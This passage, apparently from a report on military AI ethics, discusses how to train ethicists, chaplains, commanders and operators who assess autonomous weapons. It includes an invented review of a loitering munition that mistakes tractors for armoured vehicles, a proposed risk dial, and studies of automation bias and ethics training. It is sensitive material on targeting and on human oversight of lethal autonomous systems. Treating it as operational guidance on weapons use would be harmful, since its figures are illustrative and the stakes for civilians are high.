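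The case for refusing is that her signature and reputation would help make the weapons acceptable. If she objects on grounds of dignity, making the weapon more accurate does not meet her objection. The argument that somebody worse would take the job is also weaker than in George's case, because seven of the ten posts in the Pentagon's responsible-AI team are vacant and perhaps nobody would take it. If the post stayed empty, nobody would ask about the tractors, but the department would also find it harder to claim that somebody had asked.

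Whether an ethicist who objects to autonomous weapons should take the job depends on her objection. If she objects to today's weapons because they are unreliable, or because armies use them over farmland, she should take it as long as she can say so in writing and refuse to endorse a weapon, since the job exists to raise such objections. If she thinks every autonomous weapon is wrong, she should not accept a post whose main task is to approve them, because she would have to either mislead her employer or sign what she believes to be false. She could still join a panel that knows her views, as Moyes did, or teach officers the arguments against the weapons. Before accepting any post with access to secrets, she should find out what she could tell the public after resigning.

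## Training ethicists for this work

An ethicist who joins a weapons programme has to question engineers, lawyers and officers about their own subjects. She must know enough to notice when they haven't answered her, though she doesn't need to know how to do their jobs. The table lists seven subjects and, for each, a mistake she could make about the munition in the tractor case if she had never studied that subject.

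| Subject | What she should be able to do | Mistake she might otherwise make |
|---|---|---|
| Moral philosophy and just war theory | Separate blame from accountability and find the weak premise in an argument | Calling the munition acceptable because an officer has signed for it |
| IHL | Recognise when a question belongs to the lawyers | Weighing the costs and benefits of an attack that the law forbids |
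| Targeting | Trace who chose the target, when and from what information | Redesigning the operator's screen when the error is in a database |
| Machine learning | Ask what the classifier learned from and where it fails | Taking a test on tanks as evidence about tractors |
| Testing and statistics | Work out how much a trial can show | Reading 50 clean trials as proof of safety |
| Human factors | Judge whether a tired person could do what the plan assumes | Counting a three-second veto as a safeguard |
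| Giving unwelcome advice | State a risk so that a busy commander understands it and cannot deny having heard it | Mentioning the tractors in a corridor and leaving no record |

Philosophy is the subject an ethicist's colleagues are least likely to have studied. *Just War Tradition and Ethical Frameworks* (Bain 2026), a paper for a symposium at the US Army's staff college, argues that autonomous weapons do not need a new ethics because just war theory, the body of thought about when states may go to war and how they may fight, has coped with new weapons for centuries. Bain adds that a rule requiring "appropriate" human judgment implies some basis for judging. That seems right, though the theory doesn't settle how many errors by a classifier are too many. Bain also mistakenly includes an operator's ability to override the weapon in the Pentagon's account of all autonomous weapons, when only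 operator-supervised ones must have it. An ethicist who made the same mistake might never ask whether a munition had a data link.

Lucas, Syse and colleagues (2023), in *Ethical challenges in AI-enhanced military operations*, expect clearer thinking about human responsibility to improve both ethics teaching and machine design. To improve the design, someone has to turn statements about responsibility into design requirements. If the army says that the operator is responsible for each strike, the ethicist should ask the designers to show the operator the target for long enough to refuse the strike.

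Statistics is probably the subject philosophers most often lack. A munition that wrongly attacks 6% of the civilian vehicles it meets still has nearly a 1 in 20 chance of getting through 50 trials without a mistake. An ethicist who can do this calculation will ask for more trials, but her advice may be unwelcome. In his January 2026 strategy memo for the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department, Hegseth tells officials to eliminate "blockers" in areas that include test and evaluation, and to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment".

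Courage helps in that situation, and so does technique, which people can practise. An instructor could have a student face an officer who has read only the first page and wants to sign today. The student would have to name the harm in a sentence, point to the evidence, offer the least burdensome remedy, and know which more senior official to approach if the officer signs anyway.

Few people will be good at all seven subjects. A ministry could require basic knowledge of each and depth in one or two, then build teams from people with different strengths.

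### The 2020 education strategy

Congress ordered the Pentagon to plan how it would teach service members about AI, including its ethical issues. The result was the Department of Defense's *DoD AI Education Strategy* (2020), which divides the workforce into six groups: people who lead, drive, create, embed, facilitate or employ AI. None of the groups consists of ethicists. An army chaplain, Major Benjamin Reed (2024), in *The Evolution of AI Implementation in the DOD*, lists what the strategy requires for competency in AI ethics (he is not the Reed who proposed imputed accountability):

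- a clear view of how to govern AI ethically;
- an understanding of how to apply AI tools ethically;
- an awareness of the ethical risks of particular uses;
- the ability to adapt ethical principles for a command and communicate them across an organisation;
- the ability to advise on acceptable ways to reduce risk when adopting AI.

The page Reed cites is part of the curriculum for generals and senior executives. In its strategy, the department does not expect them to be AI experts, so most of the list describes somebody who can use an ethicist's advice. The last item comes close to the ethicist's own job, but advising on the munition's risk requires some knowledge of testing and the law, and the list mentions neither. The department also planned to judge the programme by measures such as the number of AI tools delivered, test scores, participants' satisfaction and the cost per student, none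 of which would show whether anyone had made a better decision.

The strategy has little force left, though nobody appears to have formally cancelled it. The department wrote it to cover five to seven years, a period that ends in 2027 at the latest. It expected the Joint AI Center to keep the strategy up to date, but that center became part of a larger office in 2022. Hegseth's memo doesn't mention the strategy. It orders each part of the department to submit a new plan for hiring and developing AI talent and requires all existing AI guidance to conform to the memo.

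Some of the old categories survive in the Marine Corps. Semper Admin's *Data and AI Workforce Roles* lists seven AI roles that the Corps uses, and they closely match ones in the strategy. But a January 2024 memo required all the services to sort their data and AI posts into 11 roles instead. GAO has found that the department's plans for its AI workforce are not fully consistent.

### The nearest thing to a standard

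One of those 11 roles is similar to an ethicist's. DoD Cyber Exchange's *AI Risk & Ethics Specialist* describes a person who teaches AI developers and assesses a system's technical and social risks throughout its life. The role was still current in January 2026, according to *DOD 8140 Deep Dive*, a briefing by a Pentagon workforce official (Isnor, 2026).

The description has 47 core items: 17 tasks, 23 knowledge areas and 7 skills. Eight of the knowledge areas are mostly about cybersecurity and, as the Department of War's *An Introduction to DoW Cyber Workforce Management* (2025) explains, apply to every role in the framework. The rest cover machine learning and risk well. A specialist must know about blind spots and unusual cases, choose suitable measures of error and find dangerous gaps in training data, so a competent specialist would probably notice the missing tractors.

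The description is much weaker on war. It omits just war theory, targeting and human factors, and mentions international law only as it applies to cybersecurity. The specialist must know the department's five ethical principles and measure whether AI tools comply with them. A person trained this way could report that the munition is "traceable" and "reliable" without asking whether anyone should send it over a farm.

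An undated War Media Agency job advertisement for the role requires a degree in mathematics, statistics or actuarial science, or an equivalent mix of courses and experience, which excludes philosophers and lawyers without that background. A weapons office might set different requirements, because a media agency deals more with private data than with air strikes. The person the agency hires must also obtain a workforce certification within six months. But in March 2025 the DoD Cyber Exchange announced that officials still had to validate the qualifications for data and AI staff before publishing them, and Isnor gives February 2028 as the date for that part of the workforce.

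The closest existing course is at the US Naval War College, which teaches mid-career and senior officers. *Naval War College Special Program Information for June 2027 Graduates* (Schultz, 2026) describes a graduate certificate in ethics and emerging military technology. Students take a compulsory elective on the ethics of technology, earn four credits beyond the usual 30, and write a paper of about 9,000 words with a faculty mentor. They may study anything from autonomous systems to genetic manipulation, so two graduates may have studied very different subjects. The U.S. Naval War College reported only ten graduates in one class. The Naval Postgraduate School planned to start a one-year master's degree in AI in July 2026 to give military leaders advanced expertise in the technology (Linehan, 2025). An officer who took both courses would be well prepared, but neither is designed to train ethicists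 to assess weapons.

No armed force appears to have published a standard, degree or examination that covers all seven subjects. Anyone can call themselves a military AI ethicist, and a ministry that hires one has to decide for itself what to test.

### Chaplains as AI ethicists

Reed proposes training army chaplains to address the shortage. The Chaplain Corps already teaches ethics across the army and sends chaplains to universities for graduate degrees in the subject through the Advanced Civil Schooling programme. Reed traces this practice to the Vietnam War. Some of these students could specialise in AI ethics, and Reed argues that the corps already has the people, experience and money. The army would avoid the cost of creating a new school or profession, though Reed gives no figures and does not say how many chaplains the army would need.

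Graduates could work in the Pentagon's AI office, where Reed says an army ethics officer already had a post. They could also work in commands supporting Army Futures Command, which developed new equipment. The army merged Futures Command into a new command in 2025, but similar posts could exist there. Some graduates would work alongside the teams that build AI tools, predicting ethical problems and passing concerns to the right authority. Others would teach at army training centres.

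The most obvious problem is a lack of technical depth. Reed, who teaches ethics at Fort Leonard Wood, has a master's degree in military ethics, which may include no statistics. The proposal doesn't name the courses that chaplains would take, and its account of an AI ethicist's duties comes from a recruitment company's website. The army could fix this fairly easily by requiring courses in machine learning and experimental design, followed by several months with a weapons testing team.

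The religious role is harder to reconcile with the job. Reed considers chaplains especially qualified because faith plays a crucial role in the development of AI. A chaplain may well have thought more about killing and conscience than an engineer. But a commander with a different faith, or none, needs reasons that do not depend on the chaplain's faith. Many chaplains could give such reasons because they are used to serving soldiers of every belief, but then their faith is not what qualifies them.

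Chaplains who do this work could also lose the special protection they have in war, which depends on their status as religious personnel. Additional Protocol I, which the United States has signed but not ratified, defines religious personnel as people "exclusively engaged in the work of their ministry", and three years of assessing munitions is not ministry in any ordinary sense. The two roles also conflict over confidentiality, because soldiers can talk to a chaplain in confidence, whereas an ethicist should put her warnings on file for investigators to read. An engineer who confesses to the chaplain that she hid the tractor results ought to know whether he is listening as a chaplain or as an ethicist.

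The chain of command is a weaker objection to using chaplains, since any officer who does this work depends on superiors for promotion. Chaplains may have a slight advantage, because senior chaplains supervise junior ones and could support one who disagreed with a commander.

Reed's plan suits teaching better than weapons assessment. Chaplains already teach ethics, and an instructor who understands AI could reach thousands of soldiers. For weapons assessment, the army would do better to open the same university places to lawyers, intelligence officers and test engineers as well, and to relieve any chaplain it chooses of pastoral work while they do the assessments.

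### What hospitals have done

American hospitals also employ people to advise on moral questions, such as whether to continue treating a patient who cannot speak for herself. Their professional body, the American Society for Bioethics and Humanities (ASBH), published its first list of core competencies in 1998. These include running difficult meetings as well as analysing cases. The draft third edition of ASBH's *Core Competencies for Healthcare Ethics Consultants* proposes adding skills for addressing how a whole organisation behaves. That work would be closer to reviewing a weapon than advising on one patient is.

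Since 2018, healthcare ethics consultants have also been able to take a certification examination. *Update on National Certification for Individuals Who Perform Ethics Consults* explains that ASBH based the content on a 2017 study of the consultant's role rather than on any one institution's course. At the time of that update, ASBH had received 225 applications and certified 209 people. The standard is modest, and ASBH's *Healthcare Ethics Consultant-Certified Program* states that the credential affirms "basic competence". Relias Media's *Task Force Aims to Grow HEC-C Program* reports that only 779 of more than 27,000 consultants, about 3%, had earned it by June 2023.

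A defence ministry could follow the same order, first studying what its ethicists do, then writing the competencies, then setting an examination. It could also be as open about its programme as ASBH has been. ASBH's *Healthcare Ethics Consultant-Certified (HEC-C) Examination Candidate Handbook* (2020) is available to anyone. *What the HEC-C?* (2020), an assessment of the programme by ethicists who had taken part, appeared in an academic journal within about a year of the first examination. The low uptake suggests that a voluntary certificate changes little. A ministry could require the certificate for certain posts, but it would then need enough qualified people to fill them.

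Other parts of the hospital model depend on conditions that armed forces lack. A hospital ethicist can usually talk to the patient or the family, who can often refuse what the doctors propose, but nobody can ask the farmer whether he accepts the munition's error rate. Hospital ethicists can also publish disguised cases for others to criticise, whereas secrecy may prevent a military ethicist from describing a weapon even to a colleague. She may never learn whether her advice was right, because the strike reports are secret or do not exist. Doctors also have a professional duty to the patient that can outweigh their employer's wishes, while officers must obey lawful orders.

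Ministries could get around some of the secrecy by having ethicists with security clearances, from another service or an allied country, review real files and mark them as examiners do. They could also write fictional files for people without clearances. Candidates for military posts could get a procurement file and two days to write advice. A multiple-choice test, which hospital ethics consultants take, cannot show whether someone would find the flaw in a contractor's report or dare to mention it.

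### An example: reviewing the munition

The following review is an illustration with invented test results. An army wants to buy the loitering munition described in the tractor case and use it for both ten-minute searches with a radio link and day-long searches without one. The contractor reports two mistaken attacks in 2,000 test encounters with civilian vehicles, or one in a thousand. The ethicist asks six questions before the purchase.

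| Question | Evidence requested | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop an attack? | Control manual and sample search plans | An operator can veto it on the short search. Nobody can on the long one. |
| What did the testers try? | Results by type of vehicle and time of day | Only 40 of the 2,000 encounters were with tractors, and both mistakes were among them, in low sun. |
| Whom will the munition meet? | Traffic counts from the intended area | About 200 civilian vehicles a day, including 60 tractors at harvest time. |
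| Can the operator veto in time? | Recordings of simulator trials | Operators stopped 11 of 20 mistaken attacks. When the munition had to wait for approval, they refused 19 of 20. |
| What have the lawyers approved? | The weapons review | Use against military vehicles. The review does not discuss day-long searches of farmland. |
| What would the army use instead? | Strike reports on existing weapons | Nobody has made the comparison. |

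The second finding puts the error rate for tractors at 5% (two mistakes in 40 encounters), fifty times the contractor's figure. Because the sample is small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6% to 17%. At the contractor's rate, a day-long search has an 18% chance of at least one mistaken attack. With 60 tractors and an error rate of 5%, the chance is about 95% (1 − 0.95<sup>60</sup>), and even at 0.6% it is about 30%. These figures rest on the same assumptions as the 18%. They also assume that the tests had the same mix of light as a normal day, which she would have to check.

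She then sends one page of advice to the official who will decide on the purchase:

1. *Do not buy the munition for day-long searches of farmland.* On present evidence it would probably attack a tractor during a day at harvest time, and nobody could stop it.
2. *Buy it for ten-minute searches only if an operator must approve each target.* The contractor should remove the veto mode, or a unit in a hurry will switch back to it.
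3. *Retrain the classifier on tractors in low sun and test it again.* If it passes 300 independent encounters with tractors without a mistake, the army can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. That would not justify day-long searches, because at 1% a day among 60 tractors would still carry a 45% chance of a mistaken attack.
4. *Ask the lawyers to review each intended use*, and to look again after the retraining.
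5. *Give the tractor results to every commander who receives the munition.*
6. *Reply in writing*, naming the person who accepts any risk that remains.

The page mixes facts with a moral judgment, and she should mark which is which. An engineer could correct the 95% calculation, but the official could accept that figure and still disagree with her judgment that the risk to farmers is too great.

The programme manager might reply that the enemy jams every radio link, so a munition that waits for approval would be useless, and that the army would otherwise fire unguided rockets into the same fields. The ethicist can't dismiss this answer, because she found no comparison with the alternatives when she asked the sixth question. She should ask for one. If it shows that the rockets would kill more farmers and that the army has no safer way to stop the armoured vehicles, she should withdraw her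 first recommendation in writing and propose the tightest limits on area and hours that would still let the munition stop the vehicles.

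## Training commanders, operators and engineers

The ethicist who reviewed the munition advised the army to give the tractor results to every commander who receives it. The results help only commanders who understand why two mistakes in 40 encounters with tractors matter more than two in 2,000 encounters with vehicles of all kinds. Commanders have to learn this in training, just as operators have to learn how low sun affects the classifier.

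### How training affects blame

People deserve blame only for harm they foresaw or should have foreseen, and training changes what they should have foreseen. Suppose an operator approves a strike on a tractor at dusk. If his instructors taught him that the classifier confuses tractors with armoured vehicles in low sun, he should have looked more carefully. If he skipped the lesson, his ignorance is his fault. If nobody offered him the lesson, whoever sent him out without it deserves most of the blame. He has to explain the strike to investigators whether or not he was at fault.

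An army can also use training to shift blame onto operators. It could show them some slides, have them tick a box, and say after an accident that they knew the risk. Training makes it fair to blame an operator only if he can act on what he learned. A trained operator who has three seconds to assess each target, or whose commander never accepts a refusal, is still a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for failures he had little power to prevent.

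In the tractor case, the army might divide the lessons like this:

| Person | What the army should teach | What the person would then be to blame for |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | How and where units will use the munition | Keeping quiet about the shortage of tractors in the training images |
| Planner | How the search area and duration affect the number of civilians the munition meets | Drawing the search area around working farms |
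| Commander | The error rate for each kind of vehicle, and how uncertain it is | Ordering a day-long search at harvest time |
| Operator | What a mistaken target looks like on the screen, and how to refuse it | Approving a vehicle that he could see was a tractor |

### Who should learn what

*Trusting AI* (Pfaff, Lowrance and colleagues, 2023), a US Army War College study, draws on two years of exercises in which the army's XVIII Airborne Corps used AI to find targets. It argues that nearly everyone in a force that relies on AI needs to know something about it, whereas an air force can work well even though most of its members cannot fly. It also cites the Nuremberg war crimes trials, where judges would not ordinarily let a commander deny knowledge of reports that had reached his headquarters. That rule is fair only if the commander can understand the reports, and someone who has never studied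 a table of error rates will learn little from one.

The army also lacked specialists. It had created personnel codes, called skill identifiers, for three kinds of AI expertise. Pfaff and colleagues searched the officer records and found three people with one of the codes and none with the other two. About 40 officers had graduated from the army's AI scholars programme, but most were going to its AI centre or other institutional posts, not to combat units. A unit that wanted a new kind of specialist could wait three years or more for the post to be approved and filled.

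They recommended more skill identifiers, posts that several kinds of specialist could fill, and possibly a technology corps to manage technical officers centrally and send them where units needed them. The army took a step in this direction in December 2025 by opening a career field for officers who specialise in AI and machine learning. The Pentagon as a whole has been slower. It told GAO in 2024 that it would label its AI jobs by September 2026 but needed more money to finish, and a year later it had reported nothing further.

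Kuennen (2023), in *Developing Leaders of Character for Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, worries more about officers' character. He worked at Air Force headquarters, and complains that the Pentagon had aimed its AI education mostly at senior leaders, product managers and developers, and had neglected the officers who would command units that use AI. He describes a workshop in Texas where cadets, students and airmen discussed a fictional case in which a target identification tool contributed to civilian deaths. They argued for half an hour about whether the analyst, the developers, the senior leaders or the operator was most responsible, before a young officer answered that it was the commander.

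That is close to the army's own rule on accountability, though it doesn't settle whether the commander deserves blame. Kuennen accepts that officers need technical competence too. He argues that a rule can specify the right choice but cannot make an officer notice that a choice exists, or give her the will to act on it. He considers click-through computer courses inadequate and wants officers to discuss cases, practise with real tools and hear regular reminders of the Pentagon's ethical principles.

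The two accounts of the school strike in Minab show why armies need both kinds of training. Staff may have ignored warnings about old intelligence, in which case they knew enough and more technical lessons would probably not have helped. Or they may have wrongly relied on the Maven targeting system to warn them, a mistake even a conscientious officer could have made.

In *Preparing USAF Operational Planners For The Ethical Fielding Of Tactical AI Technologies*, Hurley (2026) proposes leaving operators fewer difficult choices. Hurley, an Air Force fighter pilot, writes about Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters. He wants planners to keep authority over actions whose effects go beyond the immediate fight, such as changing the time of a strike or accepting a higher risk of losses. The pilot would decide whether an aircraft is hostile and whether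 to fire. Planners would write down these limits before the mission, and engineers would build them into the software. Otherwise, he argues, pilots may suffer moral injury, the lasting distress of having taken part in something they believe was wrong.

This division is sensible, but Hurley takes it too far in one respect. If planners have kept authority over the timing of a strike, he wants the machine to be able to override a pilot who tries to change it. But a pilot may want a delay because a bus has stopped beside the target. The law requires whoever carries out an attack to suspend it if it turns out to be unlawful, so the machine should always obey an order to wait or stop.

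*The Profession of Arms in an AI-Enabled World*, published in the *Australian Army Journal*, makes a broader set of proposals. It recommends AI literacy for every rank, specialist "AI officers" to supervise the software, ethics boards to review purchases, and a rule that only people may decide to use lethal force. It also proposes that "Commanders must be able to explain, challenge, and override AI decisions". Commanders can learn to challenge and override a neural network, but even its designers can't fully explain why it classified a particular tractor as a tank. It would be more realistic to require that commanders be able to explain how the system performed in tests and why they trusted it in that place.

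The Australian article also suggests giving machines names, as soldiers do with dogs, to help units work with them. Hurley rejects even the phrase "human-machine teaming" because it implies that the machine shares responsibility. He has the better case, because Kneer and Christen's participants already rated an AI pilot as partly responsible for an atrocity, and training should not encourage soldiers to think the same way.

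### A dial for risk

Pfaff and colleagues propose a device that would turn the commander's judgment into a setting on the machine. He would use a dial to show how much risk he accepts. He might set it low in a city full of civilians, and high if the enemy was about to overrun his troops. For each target, software would combine this setting with the classifier's confidence and choose one of three levels of human involvement:

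- *Maximum*: people lead every step and verify anything the AI produces.
- *Moderate*: the AI does most of the work, but a person inspects its output if it misses thresholds set by the commander, for instance confidence above 95% and a chance of unintended consequences below 5%.
- *Minimum*: the AI does everything except the last step, in which a leader reviews the target and authorises the strike.

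People are most involved when confidence and risk tolerance are both low, and least involved when both are high. The software uses fuzzy logic, which lets a score belong partly to two categories. A confidence score might count as 80% "high" and 20% "moderate", so supervision changes gradually instead of jumping at a cut-off.

The dial could help investigators by recording the risk the commander accepted. Pfaff and colleagues would hold the commander accountable for judging that risk accurately and ensuring that the software's data suited the area.

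But a classifier's confidence can differ from the chance that it is right. It can be very confident about an object unlike anything in its training images. Pfaff and colleagues themselves warn that a classifier trained on tanks in the desert will probably misjudge a tank covered in snow. If the munition labels a tractor in low sun an armoured vehicle with 97% confidence, the dial will reduce human checking just when the farmer needs it. Commanders should learn this before they get a dial, and testers should compare the confidence scores with actual results in the kind of place where the unit will fight.

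Their school bus example would make a better lesson. Suppose the software gives an 80% probability that an object is a tank. A commander might reasonably fire if the alternative is a rock, but not if it is a school bus. The software can report the alternative only if engineers have also trained it on things it must not attack. Until they do, a commander can at least learn to ask what else the object might be.

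Instructors should also check their case studies. Pfaff and colleagues present the *Vincennes* as an example of automation bias. They say the ship's Aegis system registered an airliner as an enemy fighter and the crew believed it. But according to the navy's investigation, sailors misreported what Aegis had correctly recorded. Officers who hear only the War College version will learn to distrust the machine, even though the *Vincennes* crew would have done better to read its display.

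### Practising with machines that fail

Air Force officials have said that training with the uncrewed jets would be virtual, so that the aircraft fly less and cost less to maintain. Hurley objects that simulators cannot fully reproduce the weather, the friction of a real operation or a machine's unexpected behaviour. He wants pilots to fly with the jets routinely and to practise the decisions they will face. For example, if a jet loses its target and then picks one up again, the pilot may need to confirm that it is the same target before the jet continues.

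Crews need live flights to learn how a machine behaves in the air, but they also need simulators to learn about its rare mistakes. If a machine makes one error in a thousand encounters, a crew that watches 50 live encounters has only a 5% chance of seeing an error (1 − 0.999<sup>50</sup>). In a simulator, an instructor can insert ten errors in an afternoon.

*The Profession of Arms in an AI-Enabled World* recommends exercises in which software gives plausible but flawed advice, and "AI-off" drills in which staff plan without the software. The drills might slow the loss of skill that Vallor fears. In one of the paper's examples, Australian artillery gunners let a computer calculate how to aim, but someone independently checks the result against maps and safety limits before they fire. This practice is worth copying because the check uses a different source from the computer's.

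Engineers can learn from operators too. Hurley points out that engineers who never meet operators may misunderstand how crews will use a system in combat, and may discover this only when it is too late to add safeguards. He wants experienced operators involved throughout development and testing. The designer might have learned from an afternoon with a munition crew that the crew expected to fly over farmland at dusk.

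### Courses and tools that armed forces have tried

The Pentagon's Joint AI Center (JAIC) taught its Responsible AI Champions course in 2020. Over nine weeks, 15 of the center's staff worked through case studies and discussed how the Pentagon's ethical principles applied to their jobs (JAIC, 2020). The center intended them to teach their colleagues afterwards. Participants worked in areas such as human resources, acquisition, budgeting and the center's missions, according to MeriTalk. Alka Patel, who led the course, chose not to run it as a lecture series. Since the students all came from the center, the course did not reach the crews who launch weapons.

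Mark Esper, then defense secretary, planned to extend the course to every part of the department within a year, according to *DOD Pushes Ahead on Training, Global Norms for Artificial Intelligence* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. No second class appears to have followed, and JAIC closed in 2022. JAIC called the pilot a success because of "very positive feedback" from participants, which is not evidence that they did anything differently afterwards. The need for training has grown since, because the department reported 378 uses of AI to GAO in February 2026. Newer plans are modest. *Pentagon is developing baseline AI training for personnel* (Graham, 2026) reported that a defense intelligence training board was working on requirements that an official called "very basic".

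Australia's *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, which Kate Devitt and three colleagues wrote for the country's defence science agency, provides a set of tools rather than a course. It grew out of a 2019 workshop in Canberra. Project teams use it to establish who is responsible for an AI system, how people control it, why anyone should trust it, whether its use is lawful, and how it records its actions. They work through a checklist and a table of risks, and riskier projects need a fuller plan for meeting legal and ethical requirements. An engineer on the munition would have to write down who was responsible for its performance on farmland, which she might otherwise assume was the commander's job.

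The method still has some standing in Australia, though it is not a binding rule. *The Profession of Arms in an AI-Enabled World* calls it the armed forces' "current technical analysis" and urges them to go further by stating, as the Pentagon does, that personnel remain responsible for every use of AI.

British military ethicists have tried a deck of playing cards about AI as a cheaper form of training. The format comes from the Centre for Military Ethics at King's College London, which prints a question on each card so that soldiers can argue about it during an ordinary game. The cards can reach junior soldiers who will never attend a nine-week course, and they remain usable if the teaching budget disappears. But a soldier who misunderstands how a classifier works will not find that out from a card, and there appears to be no published test of whether the AI deck changes anyone's decisions.

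### Autonomous Warfare Command

The United States is about to train many more people to use these weapons. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the adoption of drones and robots across the armed forces. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that each military department would introduce new occupational specialties, because Hegseth wants "career paths for a new generation of autonomous warfighters". He hopes to establish the command by 1 October 2027, with legislation from Congress.

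According to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), a memo of 30 November set the first deadlines for the project's leaders, who were to instruct the services on career fields for robotics by 4 December, consult Congress by the end of the year and send the president a candidate for commander by 7 January. Under the memo, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not act.

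Vincent mentions no requirement for training in ethics or law in either article, though the new specialists may still receive some. American troops already get general instruction in the law of war, and Directive 3000.09 requires the services to teach operators the limits of autonomous weapons. But a drone operator does not learn from general instruction what a 5% error rate means over a day of searching, or how to refuse a target. The services could add these subjects more easily now, while they are deciding what a robotics specialist must know, than after thousands of people have qualified without them.

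Training for the new command may also go out of date quickly. Hegseth wants operators, engineers and entrepreneurs to adapt drones in rapid cycles, which could mean new software every few weeks. An operator who learned in March that the classifier confuses tractors with armoured vehicles may be using a different one in April, with weaknesses nobody has told her about. Each update should therefore come with a short list of what the testers found, and operators should show that they understand it before they launch anything.

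### Whether training changes conduct

In the best-known test of battlefield-ethics training, which did not involve AI, the US Army trained an infantry brigade of about 3,500 soldiers between December 2007 and January 2008, halfway through the brigade's 15-month deployment in Iraq. Leaders showed film clips to their own soldiers and discussed the clips with them. The army psychiatrist Christopher Warner and his colleagues assessed the training in *The Lancet* in 2011 by comparing anonymous surveys of 397 soldiers before the training and 421 about three months after it.

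The share who admitted unnecessarily damaging or destroying private property fell from 13.6% to 5.0%. The share willing to report a member of their unit for mistreating a non-combatant rose from 36.0% to 58.9%.

These are large differences, but the study can't show that the training caused them. The whole brigade took the course, so Warner and his colleagues had no untrained group to compare it with. They surveyed a random sample of soldiers, which makes the answers more representative of the brigade but does not rule out the effects of other changes during those months. Frequent and intense combat was the strongest predictor of misconduct, so less combat in the spring could account for part of the improvement. Soldiers may also have become less willing to admit misconduct after hearing their leaders condemn it. Even after the training, about two in five did not say they would report a comrade.

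The ICRC's 2018 study *The Roots of Restraint in War* drew on research in the Australian and Philippine armies, among others, to examine why some armed forces and armed groups limit their violence. It concluded that teaching the law works better when instructors connect it to soldiers' own values, and that informal norms within a group also influence behaviour. This fits Kuennen's argument for discussion over click-through courses. It also suggests that a course is unlikely to override a unit's habits. If experienced reviewers spend 20 seconds on a target, a newcomer will probably do the same, even if she was taught to take four minutes. However, such studies rely heavily on surveys and interviews, so they provide weaker evidence about what soldiers do.

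Experiments on automation bias can show whether training changes people's behavior because they compare trained and untrained people. In 2000, Linda Skitka and her colleagues reported that teaching people about automation bias before a simulated flight made them less likely to follow a computer's wrong advice, but no better at noticing events the computer had missed. Two people working together did no better than one, so requiring a second signature may not give an army the protection it expects.

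A German experiment from 2008 tested something close to the Australian proposal for practice with flawed advice. Elin Bahner and her colleagues asked 24 people to run a simulated industrial process with help from software that diagnosed faults, and exposed some of them to the software's failures during training. Those people later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than the others did, but the training did not reliably prevent them from following a wrong one.

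In a separate study, Skitka's team told some participants they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. These participants made fewer errors than people who expected no such questions. If soldiers respond the same way, holding reviewers accountable could prevent some mistaken strikes as well as settle who must explain them. The effect would probably depend on what reviewers had to justify, since a reviewer who expects questions only about her speed has a reason to check less.

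These experiments took place in laboratories and did not involve anyone reviewing targets in a war. The comparison of West Point cadets with civilians also could not show that training caused the difference between them.

An army could get better evidence on whether a course works, at little cost, by adding known false targets to exercises and randomly assigning staff to take the course now or later. Suppose reviewers without the course catch 60% of the false targets, and the army hopes the course will raise this to 80%. With one false target per person, about 80 people in each group would give the army an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of that size. It should repeat the test six months later, after the reviewers have had time to pick up their unit's habits.
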